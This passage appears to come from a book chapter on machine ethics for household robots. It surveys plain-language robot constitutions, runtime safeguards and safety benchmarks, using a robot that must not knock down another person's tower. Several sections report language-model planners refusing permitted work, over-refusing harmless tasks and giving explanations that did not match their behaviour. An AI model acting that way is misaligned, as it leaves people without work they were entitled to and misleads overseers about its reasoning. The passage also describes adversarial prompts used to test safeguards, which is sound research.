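How the robot objects matters too. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two people a board game. One player left the room, and the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either mildly asked whether the player should be making this request or rebuked the player. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and the question too mild for the wallet request, though the evidence for the second finding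 was weaker. Earlier work by two of the researchers suggests that even asking someone to clarify an improper order can have a bad influence on that person and on bystanders. M1 would do better to refuse first and then ask whether Dana has agreed than to open with a question that makes the order sound negotiable.

The dialogue still doesn't help against the lie that fooled GI-2. An operator who knows the rule can answer that the tower is no longer Dana's, and the order then doesn't violate the rule. A real robot, Baxter, accepts a similar claim in another of Tan and colleagues' demonstrations. Baxter has learned that a red object belongs to its first user. When a second user tells it to throw the object away, it refuses and apologises. When the second user claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the order, Baxter throws it away. Tan and colleagues present this as a sign of flexibility,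 since the robot updates its beliefs and applies its rule correctly to the new ones. They are right if the people in the household tell the truth, but Baxter would protect Dana's tower from a lying operator no better than GI-2 does.

M1 can treat an operator's claim to own a tower as evidence, using the same rule as for the reprimand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that M1 has a reliable record that Dana owns the red tower and assigns a 0.05 chance that it has since become the operator's. An operator who owned the tower would claim it with probability 0.9. If an operator who didn't own it would make the same claim with probability 0.3, the claim raises the chance that the tower has changed hands to only 0.045/(0.045 + 0.285), or about 0.14. If the probability of a false claim is only 0.01, the chance rises to about 0.83. That still leaves a 0.17 chance that the tower is Dana's, which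 is above the threshold of 0.1 from the earlier penalties, so M1 should refuse in both cases and look for confirmation.

An operator whom M1 has just refused twice has a motive to lie, so M1 should treat that operator's claims as more likely to be false than those of someone who mentions a gift in passing. This is a milder form of GI/PS-1's distrust, and M1 can still take the claims into account.

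M1 can also avoid judging the operator's character. It has to refuse to destroy Dana's tower whether the order is a mistake or a trick, so the operator's motive affects only what M1 believes afterwards. Under a simple policy, M1 would accept on little evidence any statement that adds a protection, such as "that one is Dana's", but require independent confirmation of any statement that removes one. Under the same policy, Baxter's second user would have needed the first user's agreement, and the NAO robot at the edge of the table would have needed more evidence than a promise to catch it.

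People could abuse this policy as well. A visitor could stop M1's work by telling it that every tower in the room was Dana's, and the operator would have to disprove each claim. The harm is smaller, because M1 can still knock down a wrongly spared tower later. The policy also depends on M1 being able to reach the owner and recognise her, since an operator who can falsely claim to own a tower can also get a friend to pose as Dana.

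## Plain-language rules read by a language model

Every repair to M1 so far has meant writing another formula, such as an effect rule for driving, an exception for consent or a causal rule for falling towers. Many robots now use a large language model to turn orders into plans, and a programmer can give such a model the prohibition in English. The sentence goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. For M1, it could be:

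Do not destroy property that your operator does not own, unless the owner has agreed or someone is in danger.

Until recently, robots couldn't use rules written in plain English. In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into their machines because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?", as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

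### The soda-can rule as a sentence

Suppose the red tower is in front of M1 and the operator says "go straight". M1's language model receives the order, the rule and the camera image. Nobody has written line 5, but the model has learned from a huge amount of text and images in which things knock each other over, so it can probably work out that the cans will fall. It may fill other gaps in the knowledge base too:

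| Link | What general knowledge may supply | What M1 still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Driving into a stack of cans knocks it down. | How far away the stack is, and how far M1 will go |
| Indirect effects | A falling stack can bring down the next one. | The gap between the stacks |
| Owner | A mug on someone's desk is probably theirs. | That the red tower is Dana's |
| Exceptions | Owners can give things away, and an empty can in a bin is litter. | Whether Dana has agreed |
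| Hidden objects | Something may be standing behind the green tower. | Whether anything is |

The entries in the middle column save a lot of work, especially in a house full of objects that no programmer has listed. The right-hand column is much the same as for the robot with formulas. General knowledge is also a poor substitute for facts about owners, as COIN's dependence on questions showed. Vision-language models have also done badly on partly hidden objects.

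The sentence protects the tower only if the robot's software consults the model before the robot moves. If M1 sends movement orders directly to its wheels and uses the model only for orders such as "knock down the red tower", it fails the same way it did in Briggs's example.

A programmer could also check whether M1's old knowledge base contained line 5, but nobody can find the corresponding line in a language model. Testing is the only way to learn whether the model will connect "go straight" with falling cans, and the model may make the connection in one room and miss it in the next.

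### Robot constitutions

A list of such sentences is called a robot constitution. Google DeepMind used one in AutoRT, a system it presented in January 2024, in which a vision-language model and a language model chose tasks for a robot to do to gather training data. The constitution instructed the language model to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, according to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*. Such broad bans did little to hinder AutoRT, because it could always choose another task, but they would prevent a household robot from cooking dinner.

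People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generate the rules from pictures instead:

1. They take a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The vision-language model invents several contexts for the new image. For each one, it writes instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results.
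4. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad results.

A picture edited to include a chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." The same instruction can be right in one context and wrong in another. A demolition robot may cut off a table leg with a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the table may not.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. The best way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it raised no ethical conflict. One constitution made this way has 18 rules, including "I should respect the privacy and property of others." This is close to M1's prohibition, but the model must decide what counts as respect and what to do when the owner is unknown. Another rule requires the robot to obtain consent "before performing any actions". Taken literally,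 this would require M1 to ask before every turn, so the model has to work out that the rule is not meant that way.

Generated rules can have the same gaps as handwritten ones. Sermanet and colleagues therefore have a language model generate a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to handle it, and repeat until it finds no more such situations. In their example, Asimov's First Law stops a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, and the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm. The process would probably find the exceptions to M1's prohibition for consent and emergencies, but it may miss situations that the model doesn't generate. After ten rounds, the rules also tend to be long and very general.

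Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test constitutions. It contains about half a million situations and three million possible actions. Some of its questions come from the edited images. Others come from reports of injuries treated at about 100 American hospitals, which a language model turned into choices someone could have made before the injury. For example, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave without putting them up. The generated constitutions contained only rules derived from images, but they also improved the models' answers about injuries.

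The main measure is how often a model's verdict on an instruction matches people's verdict. Amending one generated constitution raised this rate from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result with any generated constitution was 84.3%, better than with a handwritten constitution or none. About one verdict in six still differed from people's, and the percentage doesn't distinguish harmless actions that the model rejected from harmful ones that it allowed, which are the only mistakes that matter for Dana.

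Many of the benchmark's generated questions are also easier than M1's, because the model can answer them from the text alone. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added 59 images with questions that depend on what the picture shows, such as whether to "place finger under this". The instruction "go straight" also depends on the picture, so results on these questions would be more informative about M1 than the overall score.

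### Turning a general rule into checks for one room

With a constitution, the language model decides whether an action is allowed. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks the plans of a robot whose planner is a language model. RoboGuard uses a model only to interpret the rules, and ordinary software enforces that interpretation.

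RoboGuard starts with a few general rules. In the experiments there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. It also receives a list of the robot's actions and a map of the regions and objects the robot has found. A second language model, which never sees the user's orders, applies each rule to this map and writes the results as formulas in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. If Dana's tower stood in region 3 and M1's rules protected property, the formula could be:

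G ¬goto(region_3)

G means "at every step", so M1 must never drive into region 3. Temporal logic can also express the order of actions:

¬push(green) W inspect(behind_green)

The sign W means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. M1 may therefore push the green tower only after looking behind it.

RoboGuard then turns the formulas into a small finite-state machine and runs the planned actions through it one by one. If M1 plans to go to region 2 and then region 3, the machine ends in a non-accepting state, and RoboGuard blocks the plan.

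The first formula forbids an action, not an outcome. Listing forbidden actions is practical here because the model writes a new list for each scene, and each list has to cover only the objects in that scene.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage never releases a plan that violates the formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are the right ones. If the model leaves region 3 out of the formulas, a plan that destroys the red tower will satisfy them, and RoboGuard will approve it. The failures in their tests came from the first stage, which sometimes involved recognising, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Most of the tests used prompts designed to make the planner produce unsafe plans. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 3% without blocking any of the harmless tasks.

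The system also needs an accurate map. In one trial with a real robot, someone ordered it to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them. This works when exploring is harmless, but M1 could damage a tower hidden behind another before the hidden tower appeared on the map.

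### Immediate and delayed hazards

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that checks each action just before the robot performs it. A vision-language model lists the visible objects and their relevant properties, such as sharpness. It then retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier ones, giving 60% of the weight to the action and 40% to the circumstances. Guided by these cases, it writes short conditions in code, for instance that the robot must not be holding a knife, fork or hammer. An ordinary Python interpreter evaluates the conditions, and the system blocks the action if it violates any of them.

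Other hazards develop over several steps. To catch these, RoboSafe derives three kinds of requirement from the order at the start of the task and compares them with what the robot has done so far:

| Requirement | Kitchen example | Possible example for M1 |
|---|---|---|
| One action must come before another. | Take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on. | Look behind the green tower before pushing it. |
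| One action must follow another within a set number of steps. | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. | Put Dana's tower back within five steps of moving it. |
| One action must follow another immediately. | (none given) | Steady a tower immediately after bumping it. |

If the robot is about to break a requirement, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue. RoboSafe measures its limits in steps rather than minutes, so a stove could still overheat during two slow steps.

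The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulated household with three planning programs, all based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They compared it with several other safeguards, including ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful, and AgentSpec, which checks actions against rules people have written in a simple formal language.

For immediate hazards, the accurate refusal rate is the share of harmful orders that the safeguard stops for the right reason. The execution success rate is the share of dangerous plans that the robot carries out, so lower is better. For delayed hazards, the safe planning rate is the share of tasks for which the robot produces a plan that meets all the requirements about order and timing. The execution success rate then measures how often it carries out such a plan, so here higher is better. It is also better for harmless tasks. The averages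 over the three planning programs were:

| Measure | No safeguard | ThinkSafe | AgentSpec | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate hazards: accurate refusal (higher is better) | 2.3% | 86.7% | 25.3% | 89.9% |
| Immediate hazards: execution (lower is better) | 84.1% | 7.6% | 66.2% | 4.8% |
| Delayed hazards: safe planning (higher is better) | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| Delayed hazards: execution (higher is better) | 8.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 32.0% |
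| Harmless tasks: execution (higher is better) | 96.2% | 24.1% | 91.2% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe handled immediate hazards well and still let the robot do most of its harmless tasks. It did the best of the group on delayed hazards, but the robot produced no safe plan for almost two thirds of those tasks. Some of these failures may have been harmless, because a robot that gets stuck also counts as failing, and long tasks are difficult for the planners anyway.

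RoboSafe had one advantage over the handwritten rules, because its memory started with eight cases based on tasks from the same collection as the test tasks, although the test tasks were different. The memory also grows as the robot works. RoboSafe stores a new case if the code for its conditions runs without an error, so it can store a case with the wrong verdict. If RoboSafe once wrongly allowed M1 to push Dana's tower, it could later retrieve that case as an example of a safe push.

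### Checking the task, the action and the commitment

The safeguards so far check a plan or an action before it starts. But the scene can change while the robot is moving. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, therefore check at three points:

- The task gate compares the order with the current camera images and can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each action that the planner proposes.
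- The commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours something, because these operations may be irreversible.

At each gate, a fast model called Jev returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The task and action gates require a score above 0.5, and the commit gate requires one above 0.3. If the score is too low at the action or commit gate, the planner has to find another way or give up. The gates and the planner share a safety policy of 13 plain-language rules.

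Zhu and colleagues tested five planners on a real robot arm, running each of 13 tasks once with LEASH and once without. They used silicone knives, a mannequin and phones without power. They counted near misses as "harm", such as carrying a cup of milk over a phone without spilling any. "Safe success" meant finishing a safe task without harm, or stopping when that was the right response.

| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
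|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 13 | 0 | 9 of 13 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Every planner caused less harm with LEASH, which is encouraging, but 13 runs is a small sample. A robot that caused harm in a fifth of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13. In simulation, each planner did 276 runs with LEASH. GPT-6 Astra again caused no harm, compared with harm in 11.2% of runs without LEASH, while Gemini 4 Argon still caused harm in 5.8% of its runs with LEASH.

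The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the written policy, because the planners without LEASH received neither. The policy probably accounts for much of the improvement. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the orders that were unsafe from the start, and the two GPT models that did best refused the rest themselves. The last of the 13 rules forbids carrying open containers of liquid over things that moisture can damage, which is the hazard in two of the physical tasks. The first four planners in the table all completed both tasks safely with LEASH, and none completed either safely without it. A plain-language rule can work well when its author anticipates the hazard, as line 5 did for M1.

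None of the 13 rules mentions ownership. Unless someone added a rule that did, the safety of Dana's tower would depend on how the planner and Jev happened to treat other people's property. The commit gate wouldn't help either, because driving into a tower doesn't involve opening a gripper or pouring, so the action gate would have to stop M1 before it set off.

### When the model is too cautious

The four stronger planners with LEASH all scored 11 because they failed the same two tasks: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and putting a small knife down close to a hand. Without LEASH, all four had declined both tasks without moving the arm. With LEASH, a few lifted the arm, but none finished. In similar simulated scenes without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra had safely completed 30 of 36 runs.

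When Zhu and colleagues asked the models why they had declined, their replies mentioned camera accuracy and calibration errors. The researchers then replaced the mannequin's arm with another object, such as a phone or a power strip. The cameras and their calibration stayed the same, but the models started work at once.

A robot should be more careful around a hand than around a phone, so the different verdicts aren't necessarily inconsistent. The explanations are the bigger problem, since poor calibration would have been a reason to decline both times. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious near people. They noticed the behaviour during development and don't report how often it happened, so it is weak evidence about how stable such verdicts are. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its verdict.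 If M1 refused to push a tower "because it may belong to Dana", a programmer couldn't be sure that deleting Dana's claim would change the answer. With the formulas, the programmer could check by running the inference again.

Safeguards can make a planner more cautious. In simulated tasks that required the robot to remember earlier information, such as an allergy, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, and adding LEASH reduced its safe successes from 66.7% to 48.9%. Planners can also be too strict without safeguards. In 15 simulated runs, the user asked for one permitted dose of a medicine and later for a second that would exceed the limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol declined even the first dose every time, with or without LEASH.

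ThinkSafe's result for harmless tasks, 24.1%, is the worst over-refusal in these tests. A reviewer that checks every action can cause this without being very strict. If it wrongly blocks 13% of harmless actions and each block ends the task, the robot will finish only 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, of harmless ten-action tasks. Letting the planner try another action after a refusal, as LEASH does, prevents many of these failures.

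### Judgement or fixed rules

The main argument for judgement is that a fixed rule covers only what its author thought of. RoboSafe gives the example of an order to turn on a microwave, which is harmless if there is food inside but dangerous if there is a metal fork. In the RoboSafe tests, a robot under AgentSpec's handwritten rules still carried out about two thirds of the dangerous plans. More handwritten rules could have covered many more of the hazards, and a rule about metal in microwaves is easy to write. But the same was true of line 5, and a house contains thousands of such combinations.

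ThinkSafe, which relies on a model's judgement, caught most of the immediate hazards but also blocked most of the harmless tasks. These results may reflect its older model and instructions more than model judgement in general. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, a newer general-purpose model, act as reviewer for GPT-6 Astra in simulation, it achieved the highest rate of safe success, 88.4%, with no harm. But each check took 12 seconds or more, which is too slow for regular use.

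Sermanet and colleagues explain why it is useful to write down rules that came from a model's own common sense. Models differ, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may have learned less about safety. People can also read a written constitution, correct it and adapt it to a particular workplace. In another test, the researchers told a model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still following its constitution. Long, detailed constitutions held up better than short, general ones, which depend more on the model having good values.

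Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, argue for going further and keeping the rules in a separate layer that people can inspect and test without touching the planner. The same planner could then run under stricter rules around people than in a simulator. In 1,000 simulated trials, their layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Filters modelled on AutoRT's constitution and on RoboGuard did equally well before an action began. Once the robot was moving, Qin and colleagues' layer detected 61.3% of violations, while the filters detected none because they check only before an action begins.

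For M1, the two approaches suit different links. A language model is the better source of effects, since it can predict that a tower may topple or that wet paint will smear without anyone having written a rule for either. Ownership and consent are better kept as explicit records, because general knowledge doesn't include what Dana agreed to, and an operator shouldn't be able to persuade the robot to ignore a recorded fact. The model could then list everything an action might destroy, and ordinary software could look up each item's owner and apply the prohibition. If the model leaves the red tower off the list, the prohibition still fails, but engineers could use a log to trace the mistake to the prediction rather than the rule.

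M1 would also have to keep checking after it sets off. Suppose it has permission to drive past the red tower, the check confirms that the route is clear, and then a wheel slips and M1 veers towards the cans. The first check was correct about the plan, but only a check during the movement can still prevent a collision.

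## Testing a rule set for gaps

Briggs found the gaps in M1's rules by imagining one situation after another. This method depends on the tester's imagination and doesn't show how many gaps are left. A more systematic tester would list everything in the room that can vary and then try combinations.

### Counting the situations

Suppose the red tower stands near the green one, and M1 receives an order that would bring the green tower down. M1 stops once the green tower has fallen. At least five factors affect whether it should obey:

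| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Order | "Knock down the green tower", "go straight" |
| View of the red tower | Clear, partly hidden, hidden |
| M1's belief about which tower is Dana's | Certain, uncertain |
| Gap between the towers | Within reach, borderline, out of reach |
| Dana's consent | Given, refused, unknown |

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Someone with enough cans could set up every combination in a few days. But each new factor multiplies the total, and ten more factors with three values each would raise it to more than six million.

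Software testers often settle for trying every pair of values at least once, which is the simplest kind of combinatorial testing. The soda-can room needs at least nine tests, because the view and the gap alone can combine in nine ways. Nine are also enough:

| Test | Order | View | Whose tower | Gap | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go straight | Clear | Uncertain | Within reach | Given |
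| 2 | Knock down | Clear | Uncertain | Borderline | Refused |
| 3 | Knock down | Clear | Certain | Out of reach | Unknown |
| 4 | Knock down | Partly hidden | Certain | Within reach | Refused |
| 5 | Go straight | Partly hidden | Certain | Borderline | Unknown |
| 6 | Knock down | Partly hidden | Uncertain | Out of reach | Given |
| 7 | Knock down | Hidden | Uncertain | Within reach | Unknown |
| 8 | Knock down | Hidden | Certain | Borderline | Given |
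| 9 | Go straight | Hidden | Certain | Out of reach | Refused |

Suppose M1's programmers made it look behind a tower before obeying an order to knock that tower down, but forgot to add the same check for movement orders. M1 will still destroy the red tower if the order is "go straight", the red tower is hidden and the gap is within reach. Tests 1, 7 and 9 each contain two of these values, but no test contains all three. M1 could therefore pass all nine tests and then drive through the green tower and knock down Dana's red one.

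Trying every combination of three values takes at least 27 tests and still might not expose the fault. Of the 108 full combinations, six contain the three values that cause the failure. In two of those six, Dana has consented, so M1 does nothing wrong by knocking her tower down. If the tester tried only one of the six, and it was one of these two, M1 would pass. To be sure of catching the fault, the tester would have to cover every combination of four values, which takes at least 54 tests, and by then it is simpler to run all 108.

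Combinatorial testing finds overlooked combinations only of factors that someone has already listed. Even running all 108 tests wouldn't show what happens when M1 is carrying a broom handle, or after it has painted the red tower green, because neither factor is on the list.

### Proving something about a model

A model checker can search far more situations than a person could set up by hand. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield used one on a simplified version of an experiment in which a small robot tries to keep two "humans" out of a hole.

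The checker needs a finite number of states, so the model represented the laboratory floor as a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The consequence engine discarded the moves that were worse for the humans, and the robot chose the remaining move that brought it closest to its goal.

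The checker verified that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't verify that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

The calculated probability of falling into the hole was zero for the first human and about 0.72 for the second. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Each of the robot's rules looks sensible, but the way they work together on this grid causes the problem.

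The grid did not predict the real robots' results well, however. The robot never lost both humans on the grid, but it had lost both in about 42% of the runs on the laboratory floor. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to their cruder environment, in which the robot could cross the whole grid in one step. The simulated humans also moved differently from the real machines, whose results depended on small variations in starting time and direction. The proof is valid for every run of the model, but it doesn't apply to a floor that the robot needs time to cross.

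A proof about M1 would have the same limitation. If towers in the model of the soda-can room always collapsed straight down, a checker could prove that knocking down the green tower never harms the red one. A proof about M1's beliefs also wouldn't protect a tower that M1 doesn't know about.

Dennis and Fisher later distinguished two things a developer might want to prove. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the least bad option according to that theory. The second is that the theory and its rules are the right ones, which they test with particular scenarios. For the smart home that refused to evacuate people at night, the scenario was a fire, in which the home had to evacuate people day or night, whatever else was true. The home's reasoning followed its theory exactly, so checking only that it applied the theory correctly would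 have found nothing wrong.

They use this case to argue against relying on approval from the people affected. The home's rules look reasonable, and many people would approve them without noticing that the cost of electricity could block an evacuation. A scenario with a definite right answer is a better test. For M1, the scenario could be one where Dana's tower is within reach and she has refused consent. The right answer is that M1 must leave the tower standing, whatever the order is and whatever M1 can see.

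### Checking the rules against each other

Some faults can be found from the rules alone, before anyone builds a model of the room. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for faults in SLEEC rules, which have a "when … then … unless" form that can also express M1's prohibition. The tool translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to search for a course of events that meets given conditions, such as that M1 obeys every rule and a particular rule applies. If there is none, the tool identifies the rules responsible.

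*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a later description of the tool, lists five kinds of fault. The examples with M1 are invented:

| Fault | Meaning | Example with M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the system has to break some rule. | M1 must knock down any tower on request, but must never knock down a tower. |
| Situational conflict | This happens only in some situations. | M1 must carry out an approved order within ten minutes, but Dana withdraws her consent after five. |
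| Redundancy | Removing the rule would allow nothing new. | M1 must not knock down red towers, and must not knock down any tower. |
| Restrictiveness | The rules keep the system from doing its job. | M1 may not move while there is a tower in the room. |
| Insufficiency | The rules still allow something unwanted. | M1 may go straight into Dana's tower. |

In nine case studies, teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers used the tool on 233 rules and found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. Such faults are evidently common even when specialists write the rules.

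Situational conflicts are especially easy to overlook. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient limits their consent during monitoring, one rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue, so the system gets stuck. The tool found this conflict and identified the two rules.

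Checking rules two at a time isn't always enough, for the same reason that checking pairs of values isn't. Suppose one rule tells M1 to leave the doorway, another keeps it out of the left half of the room, and a third keeps it out of the right half. M1 can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* describes two complementary checking methods. One checks pairs of rules as the robot carries them out over time, and the other, used by LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set.

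Of the five checks, the insufficiency check comes closest to finding M1's gap, but it requires a description of the unwanted behaviour, and anyone who can write that description has already found the gap. If someone describes the behaviour as "M1 goes straight while another person's tower is in front", the solver will quickly find that M1's SLEEC rule allows it.

The solver is also limited to the vocabulary of the rules. It can search every course of events, of any length, that the rules' terms can describe, but no others. If nobody has included a term for whether something is hidden, the solver can't construct a situation in which a hidden tower makes a difference, so it can't reveal that the rules don't account for hidden towers. A set of rules can therefore pass all five checks and still miss an important case.

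### Benchmarks as samples of situations

Nobody can write down the complete vocabulary of a language model that plans for a robot, so researchers give such models many situations and count the mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most detailed tests of this kind, with 1,092 "snapshot" tasks, each with a single picture, and 540 "trajectory" tasks, in which two to eight pictures show what has happened so far.

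For each task, the model must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the trajectory tasks, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a person. It must then identify the risk and describe a suitable next step, and the task counts as correct only if all of these answers are right. Many pictures come with several instructions, so a model can't do well just by learning which pictures look dangerous.

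The results below also include Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, before and after Cui and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 examples of safe responses:

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right, snapshot | 56.1% | 55.8% | 37.3% | 52.2% |
| Everything right, trajectory | 61.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% | 27.4% |
| Simply proceeded when it shouldn't have, snapshot | 4.6% | 6.5% | 64.7% | 7.0% |
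| Simply proceeded when it shouldn't have, trajectory | 3.4% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Didn't simply proceed when it was safe, snapshot | 49.2% | 41.7% | 1.9% | 17.4% |
| Didn't simply proceed when it was safe, trajectory | 42.1% | 26.3% | 47.4% | 71.9% |

The two leading models rarely went ahead when they should have done something else, and much of their low score comes from excessive caution. Three experts labelled a sample without seeing the official answers and matched those answers more than 90% of the time, so unclear answers can explain only a small part of the low scores. Training made the small model much safer, but it then held back in almost three quarters of the harmless trajectory tasks.

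Recognising a risk didn't always lead to a good plan. In the trajectory tasks that called for precautions, even when GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response and identified the risk, the response it proposed was inadequate 27.1% of the time. The scoring is also fairly lenient, because a model passes the check on precautions if it names at least half of the precautions in the official answer. If the official answer for M1 were "drive slowly" and "look behind the green tower", a model that mentioned only the speed would pass that check.

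Claude Opus 5.5 didn't simply go ahead with any of the 278 snapshot tasks that had a harmful purpose, but with a sample of that size, the true rate at which it would do so could still be as high as about 1%. That estimate also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what a robot will meet. They aren't, because GPT-5.6 expanded combinations of chosen features into scenarios and another model generated the videos.

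Cui and colleagues rejected pictures in which something hid a key object. That makes sense if every task needs a clear answer, but it excludes one of M1's problems, so a good score is little evidence of how well a system handles hidden towers. As in the ASIMOV benchmark, some tasks don't require the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the snapshot tasks right from the instruction alone, compared with 50.3% when it also had the picture.

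Cui and colleagues discuss physical hazards, such as exposed blades and liquids near electrical equipment, as well as unclear instructions and harmful intentions, but they don't discuss ownership. A model could handle all the hazards they discuss without checking who owns the tower it is about to knock down.

An older benchmark, *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), does include damage to objects. It has 1,350 hazardous instructions for 45 simulated rooms, split equally among those that would harm a person, the surroundings and the robot itself. The five models tested refused between 32% and 90% of the instructions to harm people, but only between 2% and 28% of those to damage the surroundings. GPT-4o, for example, refused 84.7% of the first kind and 11.6% of the second. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may refuse far more, but whether the difference remains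 is worth checking.

Even a high refusal rate on these instructions wouldn't show that a model respects property. Under M1's prohibition, the right response to one of them, "destroy all furniture in the room", depends on who owns the furniture. The operator may be clearing out their own flat before a renovation. The instruction also explicitly mentions the damage, so a model that refuses it might still accept an order to go straight when doing so would break something.

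Other tests look at hazards that arise while a robot is working. *IS-Bench* (2025) has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks. *EMBGuard* (2026), which uses *IS-Bench* to test a safeguard, describes the benchmark's two kinds of safety goal. The robot must meet some just before it takes a particular action, and others only once it has finished. For M1, "the space behind the green tower is known to be empty" would be a goal of the first kind, and "Dana's tower is standing" could be one of the second. Checking only the second kind would miss a robot that knocks down her tower and rebuilds it.

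According to *IS-Bench*, even the best models of the time often failed to deal with risks, mainly because they didn't recognise them. Asking the models to reason about safety helped, but they then completed fewer tasks. The benchmark leaves out what people do while the robot is working, so it wouldn't include Dana moving her tower while M1 is facing the other way.

A good test of M1's prohibition would keep the picture and the order the same and vary only the facts about ownership and consent. M1 should knock the tower down if it belongs to the operator, leave it alone if it is Dana's, and ask or refuse if the owner is unknown. This would distinguish a robot that follows the rule from one that tends not to knock anything over. The 108 combinations could supply the first set of tasks, with a few objects other than towers added to check that what the robot has learned isn't limited to soda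 cans.

### What no program can check

All these methods can miss something, and it is mathematically impossible for a program to check every possible robot. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) shows this with a variant of the trolley problem.

Suppose an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She says she has reformed and hands over the complete source code. A robot must hold her while it determines whether the software could ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working. It must eventually release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it isn't. The robot has all the relevant information, nothing happens by chance, and exactly one of the two choices is right. Even so, no algorithm can make the right choice for every program she might have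 written.

The proof is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this question correctly in every case:

1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. Then someone could write a program D that reads the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
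3. Now give D its own code. If D stops, H must have answered no, which was wrong. If D runs forever, H must have answered yes, which was also wrong. So H can't exist.

If the engineer promised that her software always finishes quickly, the robot could test any single input, but there would still be infinitely many to test. The robot would eventually find an input that causes a disaster if one exists, but otherwise it would go on testing forever and never release her.

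The same argument applies to the robot's own program as well as to the switch software. No checker can correctly determine, for every robot program and every prohibition, whether the program will ever violate the prohibition.

Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their situation is artificial and that an algorithm can still give the right answer for some programs. One possible reply is that real robots have limited memory and a developer can also limit the setting. A finite system has a finite number of states, so a checker can in principle go through all of them, as Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's did with the grid. The 108 combinations in the soda-can room are easy to check.

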